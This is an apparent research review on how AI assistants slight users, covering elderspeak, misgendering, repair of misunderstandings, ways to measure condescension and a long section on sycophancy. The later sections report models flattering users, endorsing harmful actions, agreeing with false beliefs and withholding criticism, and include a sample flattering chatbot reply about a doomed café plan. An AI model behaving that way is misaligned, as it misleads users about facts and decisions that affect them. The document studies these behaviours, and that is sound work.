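*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) suggests that models may respond more strongly to what people say about themselves than to how they write. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that politeness varied between identities in no consistent direction, so it's hard to say that the models were ruder to anyone in particular. The job guesses in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) are judgements about speakers, not replies to them, and a model might rate someone's prospects poorly but still answer them courteously.

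The worry is still reasonable, but we can't assume the 2024 figures describe today's chatbots. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models now in use, and newer models might condescend less or do it more subtly.

### Talking to adults as if they were children

Elderspeak is a way of talking to older adults that sounds like baby talk. Speakers slow down, raise their pitch, exaggerate their intonation and say "we" when they mean "you". *The two faces of elderspeak* gives the example of a nurse handing out medicine: "Alright dear, here comes our pill." It also cites research that found elderspeak in almost a quarter of utterances to older people and in two out of three nursing home conversations.

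Carers who use elderspeak often mean it kindly. But according to *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, earlier studies have linked it to lower self-esteem, feeling patronised and, among people with dementia, more resistance to care. These links don't prove that elderspeak caused the problems, since carers may use it more with people who are already struggling.

The research concerns human speakers, but it helps explain why Joan might mind her assistant's "Good girl!" when a thirty-year-old customer could find it funny. Joan may have heard the same tone from a receptionist and a pharmacist that week, so the assistant's remark may seem to her to confirm that everybody now sees her as incapable. Disabled adults of any age who are used to the "baby voice" that Cureton describes could react the same way.

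Developers could find out which features of speech cause offence by using the method from *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful* (Shaw, Ward and Weimar, 2023). The researchers played 41 recordings of nursing staff to 31 older adults, who rated how patronising and respectful each sounded. Some recordings were neutral, others contained one feature of elderspeak, such as a pet name, and others combined such a feature with exaggerated intonation. A company could record Joan's reminder in the same three ways. It might learn that "sweetheart" is harmless in an ordinary voice, or that slow speech, which some people with poor hearing need, is welcome as long as it isn't sing-song.

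### Misgendering

Misgendering means referring to someone as a gender they are not. A telephone system might do this by guessing from a caller's voice and calling a woman "sir". Such a system is likely to misgender trans people more often than others, and each mistake probably hurts them more. A woman with a cold may shrug off "sir", but a trans woman who has spent years correcting people may hear it as another refusal to accept who she is.

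A system can cause the same harm without guessing, by relying on its records. The trans respondent's bank app kept using their legal name, which the bank probably considered accurate. In this case the remedy is unusually easy, because hardly any automated message needs "sir" or "madam", and an app can store the name a customer goes by next to the one on their passport.

### Repairing a misunderstanding

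Even good systems sometimes mishear people, so what the system says next matters. Communication repair is what speakers do to recover from a misunderstanding, such as apologising, rephrasing or checking what the other person meant.

In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) set out to learn what needed repairing by holding sessions with 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of them multilingual, who had bad experiences with voice assistants. Participants told a story about a frustrating experience, drew their assistant as a person, and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. The researchers identified six harms from these accounts.

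| Harm | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|
| Conflict with other people | A family blamed a grandmother for phoning the wrong relatives, though she was giving Siri the right commands |
| Loss of service | A man went back to a paper journal after his assistant entered meetings wrongly |
| Extra work | Users repeated themselves or did the task by hand |
| Harm to identity and culture | A woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names to call them |
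| Physical danger | A driver got lost because the navigation didn't understand spoken directions |
| Emotional harm | A man who was already texting bad news had to deal with transcription errors too |

Only some of these are social-interactional harms. A missed meeting is mainly a practical problem, but in several stories people assumed that the user had made the mistake. The grandmother's family kept telling her to say the commands correctly until they visited and saw that she was already doing so. Another man tried to order Indian spices by their English and Hindi names, failed with both, and wondered whether he needed "accent training".

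Wenzel and Kaufman therefore propose blame redirection, in which the assistant makes clear when explaining an error that the user didn't cause it. They also recommend cultural sensitivity, which could start with recognising more names, and occasional affirmations that remind users of something they value about themselves or their culture.

Other researchers have tested parts of the first idea. Wenzel et al. cite a study by Cuadra and colleagues in which people responded better to an assistant that admitted "It seems like I made a mistake" than to one that said "Sorry, I didn't get that". Another study found that assistants seemed more intelligent and likeable if they accepted blame and apologised sincerely. But neither study focused on people whom assistants often misunderstand, and better ratings of an assistant don't show that users' self-esteem recovered. If people can know that the software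 is at fault and still feel inadequate, an admission of fault may not be enough to restore their self-esteem.

The participants had written affirmations they would like to hear, but hadn't used an assistant that said them. In 2024, Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* reported that Wenzel was testing some of them in a follow-up study. Psychologists have found that affirming people's values can protect them when something threatens their identity, so the idea is reasonable. But someone who asks for the weather and is told that their culture is valuable may feel as patronised as the ChatGPT users who were told that they weren't broken. Wenzel and Kaufman are aware of this risk, and note that such interventions work better when they are subtle and don't treat the person as weak.

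Any repair also has to be short, because people use voice assistants to save time. A driver who needs directions doesn't want an explanation of the lack of diversity in speech data. One participant said of her assistant, "When I correct people in real life, they learn!" She would probably benefit more from an assistant that remembered how to pronounce her relatives' names than from a good apology.

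## How can these harms be measured?

Researchers can study whether an assistant talks down to people by asking its users, watching what they do, or examining what the assistant says. Corvi and colleagues distinguish between an act and its effects. "Good girl!" in a transcript from Joan's medicine assistant is evidence of a condescending act, but the transcript can't show whether it humiliated her.

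### Collecting people's own accounts

A questionnaire covers only the harms its writers have thought of, so it makes sense to let people describe their experiences first. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 283 American adults between July and September 2024. All of them reported personal experience of mental health problems and some negative psychological effect from using a chatbot. Participants described what had happened in their own words before choosing from a list of chatbot behaviours, so the list was less likely to shape their accounts.

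The researchers analysed 290 incidents from 279 of these people. About 70% involved ChatGPT, and the most common purpose was getting advice. From the accounts they built a taxonomy with three parts:

| Part | Categories | How the researchers grouped them |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | 19 | Harmful or inappropriate content, manipulation, violations of trust and safety, inappropriate delivery |
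| Psychological impact | 21 | Effects on dealings with AI, behaviour, emotions, mental health, psychological safety, identity and self-perception |
| The user's context | 15 | Personal background, psychological state, purpose and setting |

Inappropriate delivery is the category closest to social-interactional harm, and includes disrespect, insensitivity to emotions and excessive positivity. One person complained of a condescending tone towards their Mormon faith, and another felt that a chatbot had dismissed their problem with a friend by being cheerful. But some slights are in other categories. For example, someone who shared a photo of themselves got unrequested advice on changing their appearance, which the researchers classed as harmful content.

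About half of the incidents interfered with people's daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28% and a year or more in 8%. These figures suggest that a bad exchange can affect people after it ends, though someone who was already depressed might blame a chatbot for weeks that would have been bad anyway. The survey can't show how common such incidents are, because only people who had experienced one could take part.

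Chandra and colleagues also used the accounts to write short composite stories about how context changes the impact. In two of them, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion. John, who is restless but coping, loses some trust in the chatbot. The chatbot tells Leah, who is struggling with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she comes to physical harm. A researcher who counted only harmful suggestions would score both exchanges the same.

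### Questionnaires

Once researchers know what they are looking for, they can ask many people the same questions and compare the answers. The table shows three things they could measure, with example items invented for Joan's assistant. The items resemble those in standard questionnaires, where people say how strongly they agree with each statement.

| What it measures | Sample item | What it can miss |
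|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | "Right now, I feel good about myself." | The cause, since a quarrel with her daughter would lower Joan's score too |
| Satisfaction of basic psychological needs | "Using the assistant, I feel capable of managing my medicine." | Flattery, which can make people feel more capable than they are |
| Interpersonal justice, meaning polite and respectful treatment | "The assistant treats me with respect." | Mistreatment of people who have learned to expect little |

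Interpersonal justice best matches social-interactional harm because it directly concerns how people are treated. Psychologists mostly use it to study how people in authority, such as managers, treat others, and some users may find it odd to rate how politely a medicine reminder treats them. A more specific item, such as "The assistant talks to me as if I were a child", would be easier to answer but might suggest a complaint that users did not already have. Researchers can reduce this problem by also including favourable statements.

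The timing of the questions matters too. Wenzel et al. asked people about their self-esteem straight after a call with a voice assistant, which is a good way to detect brief hurt. To find out whether months of baby talk make Joan less confident, researchers would have to question her repeatedly over that time, when many other events in her life could also affect her confidence.

### Recording experiences as they happen

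People recalling a month of reminders will probably remember the most annoying ones and forget the rest. Experience sampling avoids this by having people record daily experiences as they happen. Alberts used it for the notification diaries, which captured exact wording and circumstances, as well as irritations too small to mention in an interview a month later.

Those diaries couldn't show what share of reminders bother people. A researcher could estimate it by asking about reminders chosen at random. If Joan gets 60 reminders in two months, the researcher could use her phone to ask her about 20 of them. If five of those bothered her, a reasonable guess is that about a quarter of all 60 did.

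Experience sampling can add to the harm it measures, since repeatedly prompting people by phone to report whether they feel nagged is itself a form of nagging. Participants may also notice more slights because they are looking out for them. Some of the people who most need reminders, such as those with memory loss, may be unable to keep up a diary without help.

### Comparing two versions

Joan's diary might show that she felt low after hearing "Good girl!", but she could have felt low already. Researchers can test whether the phrase lowers people's mood by randomly assigning them to versions of a system that differ only in whether they use it. The experiments by Wenzel et al. and by Harari and Amir used this method.

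Such comparisons often need many participants because most slights have small effects. With about 64 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, they need nearly 400 people in each group. A study with 20 people per group that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a phrase is harmless.

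Experiments tend to be short, and participants often only imagine the interaction. Researchers can't ethically have a chatbot insult depressed people for a month. But they can compare a product's existing wording with a gentler version, so that nobody is treated worse than customers already are.

### Watching what people do

Companies already record when users delete an app, turn off reminders or stop replying. These records cost little to collect and don't require users to admit to hurt feelings. They are also the best evidence of practical consequences, such as Joan missing her lithium because she silenced the assistant.

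Usage records don't show why someone stopped using a system. Joan might turn off her medication reminders because she feels patronised or because she has bought a pill box. Continued use is just as ambiguous, since an employer may require it or flattery may keep people coming back.

People's behavior can also contradict what they say, as in Li and colleagues' small study of exercise chatbots. Neither is the true measure of how a system treats people, because someone can dislike a coach who helps them.

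### Letting a language model rate the replies

Paying people to read millions of replies would cost too much, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used LLM judges to test whether models follow rules that developers have published. The researchers collected 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each rule, and the researchers kept 20 per rule. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and the LLM judges marked whether each answer followed the rule.

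One of OpenAI's rules is that models should avoid "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language". In the accompanying example, a user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state. The bad reply puts "state" in quotation marks and points out that Massachusetts is really a commonwealth, while the good one asks if the user has a favourite place there. Both replies are friendly, so a search for rude words would not distinguish between them.

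When a model from the same company acted as judge, Anthropic's models from 2024 and early 2025 followed their developer's rules in 82% of cases, compared with 76% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's from the same period. The percentages cover everything from extremist content to formatting, so a model could score well and still be condescending. They also don't measure how often models break rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that had produced a range of good and bad answers.

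LLM judges can take a rule too literally. One of OpenAI's rules required models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. When a user asked how to resuscitate an unconscious friend, all the judges failed replies that gave proper instructions. The rule on condescension also warns against "over-explaining", so a judge that applied it just as literally might fail an assistant for explaining to Joan why lithium is dangerous at high doses.

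In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a judge label the tone of replies from two models that accept spoken questions, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. It had to choose one of six labels: supportive, neutral, patronising, dismissive, moralising or condescending. "Patronising" meant helping while assuming that the user wasn't very competent, and "condescending" meant scolding or belittling them. Both models answered ordinary questions in a neutral tone. When asked for something harmful, Phi-4 tended to be dismissive and Qwen2 to moralise.

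This judge would probably miss much of what is wrong with Joan's reminder. It used only the text of each reply, so it couldn't detect a sing-song voice. It also labelled each reply by its dominant tone, so a long, helpful reply that ended with "Good girl!" might count as supportive. A developer could fix the second problem by having the judge check whether a reply contains anything patronising at all.

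### How false alarms distort the results

Even a fairly accurate judge can give misleading results when a problem is rare. Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 replies and 2% of them are condescending. A judge catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending replies | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other replies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
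| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 650 replies as condescending, but only 160 of them are, so about three in four flags are wrong. Its estimate that 6.5% of replies are condescending is more than three times the true figure. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 times as many acceptable replies as condescending ones.

The errors also make improvement harder to see. If the developers halved the true rate to 1%, the judge would flag 80 condescending replies and 495 that are not condescending. The reported rate would fall only from 6.5% to 5.75%, and the developers might conclude that their work had little effect.

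If the developers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divide by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate:

(6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2%

This gives the right answer, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the developers believed the rate was 4%, they would get an estimate of 3.3%, and if they believed it was 6%, they would get 0.7%. They can measure the rate accurately only by having people check many replies, including ones the judge passed. Checking only the flagged replies would reveal the false alarms but not the 40 condescending replies the judge missed.

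### Do the judges agree with people?

The judge in this example is right about 94.7% of replies, which sounds impressive. But a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, chance would produce 91.8% agreement because nearly all replies are acceptable and the judge passes most of them. The judge's kappa is about 0.36, and the judge that never flags anything gets 0.

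Ahmed and colleagues had three people mark 60 replies against OpenAI's rules. Agreement (kappa) was 0.23 for one pair, 0.01 for another and −0.02 for the third. The three people's average kappas with the three LLM judges were 0.25, 0.17 and 0.00. The LLM judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but that is easy to achieve when people barely agree.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to most replies following the rules. This can lower kappa, but values near zero still mean that the raters didn't pick out the same replies as failures. The LLM judges also disagreed, with Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Their scores for the same model could differ by more than nine percentage points. Both slightly favoured their own replies when applying their own company's rules.

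Aloufi and colleagues compared their judge with one person, a co-author who researches AI security. The two chose the same tone for 92% of replies in a test of fairness but only 64% in a test with deliberately distorted audio. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and agreement is easy when many replies are plainly neutral. They also combine all six labels, so the judge could still have been poor at recognising patronising replies.

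### Why single replies are not enough

Some slights depend on what was said earlier, so a judge that reads one reply at a time misses them. Interactive evaluation instead examines whole conversations, or a series of them, and their effects on the user.

Researchers can get those conversations in several ways. Logs of real chats show how people behave when nobody has given them a task, but they are private and don't by themselves show how anyone felt. Volunteers can talk to a system and answer questions afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. A language model can also play the user, which lets researchers test situations too distressing for volunteers. But a simulated Joan might be a stereotype of an old woman, and she can't have her feelings hurt, so simulation shows what an assistant does over 50 turns better than it shows whether anyone would mind.

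These approaches can also support each other. Once an experiment has shown that a pattern, such as repeated unrequested corrections, hurts people, developers can search for it automatically with more confidence that it matters.

*CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether assistants keep track of a user's circumstances over a short conversation. The user first mentions something important, such as a severe allergy, a phobia, a disability or a past trauma, along with some trivial facts. After three trivia questions, they eagerly ask whether they should do something that would be dangerous or distressing for them. In some versions, they also mention friends or relatives who would love to do it. The assistant passes if its answer takes the important fact into account.

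Ten models went through five scenarios with 337 conversations each. On average, they passed 75% of the time when only the user was involved, but 43% when three other people were keen on the activity. The models date from 2024, so these scores describe an earlier generation. In a further test with six of them, telling a model to "be helpful and harmless" raised the pass rate only from 48% to 52%, while asking it to consider the user's personal risks and sensitivities raised it to 95%. The models could evidently use this information but often didn't unless prompted.

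While designing the test, the researchers told four models that the user's father had died the day before, and all four responded with sympathy. After two unrelated questions, the researchers asked what to do for Father's Day, and three of the four suggested things to do with or give to "your dad". So Alberts's example of the tactless Father's Day reminder was quite realistic, although here the user had brought up Father's Day.

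Llama 3.1, the model that judged the CURATe replies, agreed with two of the researchers on 96% and 100% of a sample of clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 and 1.00. This is far better agreement than in SpecEval, probably because it is easier to check whether a reply takes account of a peanut allergy than whether it is condescending. CURATe does not test for condescension, so an assistant that told a wheelchair user, "You poor thing, mountains aren't for people like you", would pass because its reply took account of the wheelchair. Its five-turn conversations can also reveal forgetfulness but not the effects of months of over-helping.

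### A study of one assistant

The company behind Joan's assistant could test whether its endearments and praise do harm by recruiting 400 older people who are new to the assistant, since existing customers who couldn't stand it have probably already left. For eight weeks, a random half would get the usual reminders, with the endearments and praise. The others would hear "It's time for your tablet" in an ordinary voice, at the same times and with the same doses.

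The company could combine several methods:

- Everyone rates how respectfully the assistant treats them, and how confident they feel about managing their medicine, at the start, after four weeks and at the end.
- A few times a week, after a randomly chosen reminder, the assistant asks one short question about how it came across. The possible answers include pleasant ones.
- The system records who turns reminders off or stops confirming their tablets, and people who quit can say why.
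- An LLM judge rates the wording, while people listen to a random sample of recordings that includes some the judge has passed.

With 200 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. The company should decide in advance which measure matters most, perhaps the rating of respect after eight weeks. If it tested twelve unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the wording had no effect.

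The study should also keep surveying people who stop using the assistant. Those who feel most insulted are the most likely to leave, so an analysis of only the remaining users could make the baby talk look popular. Because a missed lithium tablet is dangerous, someone independent should monitor missed doses and be able to stop the study.

### When raters disagree

Suppose ten people listen to a recording of "Time for our little tablet, sweetheart!" and three of them find it patronising. By majority vote, the reminder would count as acceptable, even if those three were the only raters over 70 and so the people whose experience is most like Joan's.

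Adding more raters wouldn't solve this if most of them were still young. Fleisig and colleagues did better by asking native speakers of each variety of English to judge the replies to that variety. In both the audio evaluation and CURATe, the human judges were members of the research team. That is reasonable for checking whether a reply mentions an allergy, but less so for deciding whether it is patronising.

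Who should judge also depends on whether the question is about the act or its effect. If Joan says that her medicine reminder humiliated her, she isn't wrong about her own feelings just because ten raters find it charming. To decide whether the reminder is condescending, or whether to change it for everyone, it would help to ask a range of people who take daily medicine and have some experience of being talked down to. They will disagree as well, so researchers should publish how each group voted instead of a single verdict.

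The company still has to choose a default. If most older raters dislike "sweetheart", it should probably start with a version that leaves the word out and let people change it. But a panel's disapproval is no reason to stop using the word with Joan if she likes it.

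## Does avoiding offence make a system less honest?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to skip their sister's wedding. "You did what was right for you" is less likely to offend them than "Yes, you should have gone", even if the second answer is better advice. Models trained on what users like may learn to spare people's feelings by agreeing with them or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, which researchers call sycophancy.

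### How training could reward agreement

Developers often show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. The people choosing may not know which reply is correct, and some will pick the more pleasant one. Even a slight preference for replies that agree with the user could affect the model if it recurs across many thousands of comparisons.

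Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreeable replies in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

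Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. Human feedback can therefore train a model to flatter people, but how strongly it does so seems to depend on who gives the feedback and what developers ask them to judge.

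### Sycophancy as too much tact

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's face, or public self-image. A chatbot can protect face by taking the user's side, or by avoiding correction and firm advice. The paper's test, ELEPHANT, compared eight models' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with people's answers to the same requests.

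| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or suggests instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Offers only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they behaved badly. When the top comment said the poster was in the wrong, the models disagreed 42% of the time on average. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

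The rubbish example is clearly sycophantic, but some of the behaviour in the table is barely a fault. Telling an anxious person that their feelings are understandable needn't mislead them, and strangers on the internet aren't always a good standard for tact. Reassurance also doesn't reliably prevent offence. The ChatGPT users who resented being told they weren't broken had received the kind of validation this test counts as protecting face. A model that reassured people less might have been more direct and less condescending.

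### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either sided with them or didn't. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its replies were better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

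In another experiment, participants imagined a conflict and read a reply that was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. The reply's style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether it agreed with them made a large difference to both. This suggests that a developer can't undo the effects of bad advice by making it sound colder.

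The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people more contrite, rather than agreeable replies making them less contrite. Critical replies can also be wrong, and someone who had behaved well in a real conflict might have been better off with the agreeable chatbot.

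### Warmth and accuracy

A friendly tone may also make a model more likely to agree with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their meaning. The researchers trained five models on these rewrites, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

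The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

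Nearly all the models did about as well after the training as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so.

This is good evidence that changing a model's tone can accidentally change its content, because the researchers tried to change only the tone. But the warm rewrites used validating language as well as friendly words, so the models may have learned to validate whatever users said. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether training on examples of warm but honest disagreement would avoid the problem.

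A system can also avoid offence without being warm. Participants in the notification study wanted a neutral tone, which is closer to the cold style, and the cold style did little or no harm to accuracy.

### Judging a stranger and answering a user

People often criticise a friend's behaviour behind their back but not to their face. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models do the same with users. They first asked each model to evaluate the narrator of a Reddit post, then sent it the same post as if the user had written it, with no further instructions.

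One narrator had served on a jury, recognised the defendant as a bully from college and pushed the other jurors to convict him. When a model was asked about the narrator, it called the conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the user was the juror, it said the experience must have been surprising and only suggested that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial". When it also had a note that the user had been sad lately, it said some satisfaction with the outcome was understandable.

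In replies to 200 posts about conflicts, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements. They rarely added criticism. A note that the user was lonely raised the share of withheld judgements by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a note that the user was joyful. In a second set of posts, about unpopular opinions, models told that the user was upset often took no position. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy, and it may be hard to notice because a reply that avoids the question can look balanced.

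Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. The researchers asked for an evaluation of the stranger but not of the user, and a person who only hears a story may also keep their judgment to themselves. This explanation is weaker when the person posting plainly wanted to know if they had been wrong.

Newer models did better in a different test. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compared the blame models assigned when the user told the story with the blame they assigned when a neutral account described the same events. A score of 0.5 means a model was no more lenient towards the user when the user told the story, and higher scores mean more leniency. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The test covered only moral conflicts, so the newer models could still give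 in to users on other subjects.

Information about the user can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Remembering sensitive subjects can keep an assistant from sending a tactless Father's Day reminder, but it might also make the assistant less willing to disagree.

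### Disagreeing without dismissing

Isley and colleagues argue that tests of social sycophancy confuse deferring to someone with taking their view seriously. They call the second behaviour receptiveness. Suppose a user loves a poem that a model would otherwise judge to be bad. A receptive reply could acknowledge what the user sees in the poem and then explain its flaws, while a sycophantic reply would call it excellent. A reply that says only "I like the poem" would be sycophantic without being receptive.

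To show that tests can count a receptive tone as sycophancy, researchers had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told posters they were in the wrong. The rewrites were more receptive and kept the same verdict 97.9% of the time, but they scored as much more sycophantic on measures taken mostly from ELEPHANT. Training a model to do well on those measures might therefore make it ruder without making it more honest.

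They then showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same verdict, one original and one more receptive. People rated the receptive versions of Reddit comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was just as strong, at 1.66 points, among participants who agreed that the poster was in the wrong, so they weren't simply pleased to see the poster treated leniently.

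Model-written replies improved by only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly receptive. Reddit comments are often harsh, so their larger improvement mostly shows that people dislike harshness. The participants were also judging advice to somebody else. A person who has just learned that they behaved badly might prefer a reply that excuses them, as Cheng's participants did.

### Does penalising condescension reward flattery?

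To reduce slights, a developer could have an LLM judge mark down condescending replies during training. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how this could go wrong. They had Claude write marking instructions for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and courtesy, and trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to earn high marks.

The instructions for "professional courtesy" told the judge to favour replies that avoid "any language that could be perceived as condescending or corrective". Those for "respect for expertise" told it to penalise condescension and over-explaining, but also to favour replies that defer to the user's claims. In both cases, a model could earn marks for not telling users they were mistaken, as well as for not talking down to them.

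For each value, the researchers trained another copy of the model on opposite instructions, which rewarded traits such as directness and correction. The models trained on the appealing values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a model with neutral instructions. The difference was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values. On a finer scale, professional courtesy was one of only two values that made the model clearly more agreeable than the neutral version.

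So penalising condescension can reward flattery if the instructions also treat correction as an insult. The experiment doesn't show that penalising condescension alone would do this, because neither set of instructions separated the two. The researchers had also picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. When they tried 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others, such as "realistic expectations" and "clinical precision", reduced it. A developer could try penalising both condescension and any failure to correct an important mistake, then check whether agreement still rises.

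### A business plan that will fail

Suppose Nadia wants to leave her job and open a café, and asks a chatbot what it thinks of her plan. She expects 40 customers a day, 26 days a month, and would earn £4 from each after paying for ingredients. That comes to £4,160 a month, but rent and wages would cost £7,500. She would have £25,000 left after fitting out the café. The chatbot could answer in three ways:

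- **Blunt:** "This will fail. You'd lose £3,340 a month and run out of money in the eighth month. Did you even check the sums?"
- **Flattering:** "What a wonderful idea! Your ten years as a baker really shine through. Money is tight for every new café, but with your talent I'm sure people will find you."
- **Respectful:** "On these figures, the café will fail. It would lose £3,340 a month, and your money would run out in the eighth month. You'd need about 73 customers a day to break even, and you expect 40. Your ten years as a baker will help with the food, but they don't close that gap. I wouldn't sign a lease unless you can find a cheaper site or good evidence of more customers."

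| Fact | Blunt | Flattering | Respectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan fails on her own figures | Yes | No | Yes |
| She would lose £3,340 a month | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her money runs out in the eighth month | Yes | No | Yes |
| She needs about 73 customers a day | No | No | Yes |
| Her baking experience is an advantage | No | Yes | Yes |

The last sentence of the blunt reply only insults Nadia, and cutting it would lose no information about the café. The reply would then be brief but not disrespectful, and some people would prefer it to the longer version. The flattering reply contains little that a fact-checker could mark as false, but it leaves out everything she needs to know before she resigns. It is also disrespectful, because it treats her as someone who can't cope with bad news.

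Tone and content are easiest to separate if the model reaches a judgement before choosing how to word it. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its leniency score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it first wrote an answer and then reworded it without changing the judgement, the score rose only to 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern. For Nadia, this would mean doing the sums and reaching a verdict before choosing the words.

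The separation is less clear for expressions of doubt, which often soften disagreement. "The café might struggle" is gentler than "the café will fail", but it also makes a weaker claim. The reply should express doubt if Nadia's forecast of 40 customers is a guess, but not just to make her feel better. The respectful version allows for that uncertainty by saying "on these figures". A developer could check whether the softer wording changed the message by asking people, after they read each version, how likely the café is to survive. If the respectful reply left them more hopeful than the blunt one, it might have.

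Even the best wording may upset Nadia, because the sums themselves are bad news. If the respectful reply upsets her, that does not mean the chatbot treated her badly. A system could prevent her disappointment only by hiding the loss from her.

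## How should these harms be weighed against the benefits?

A company could avoid demeaning anyone with its medication reminders by sending none, but some customers would then miss doses and fall ill. It has to weigh hurt feelings against missed doses only if it can't send reminders without demeaning people. Often it can, so it should look for inexpensive fixes before deciding how much offence the health benefits justify.

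### A procedure

1. List what users gain from the system. A reminder may help someone take a tablet on time, and some people find it easier to admit a lapse to a machine because they feel less judged by it.
2. List the slights. Estimate how often each occurs, how much it hurts, how long the hurt lasts and whether it builds up. Feinberg's tests for serious offence can help with severity.
3. Find out who bears the slights, and whether the same people get the benefits.
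4. Ask whether different wording would remove a slight without reducing any benefit. If so, change the wording and cross the slight off the list.
5. Compare the options for dealing with the slights that remain.

The first step is to leave out benefits that go only to the company, such as more time spent in its app. These can be hard to separate from what users gain. For example, a pharmacy's reminders help patients take their tablets, but they also increase its sales. A nudge is a design that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others, usually for their own good, while a dark pattern usually serves the company. In their notification study, Alberts and colleagues say the boundary is fuzzy, because intentions are rarely clear-cut and people can frame almost anything as in someone's best interest.

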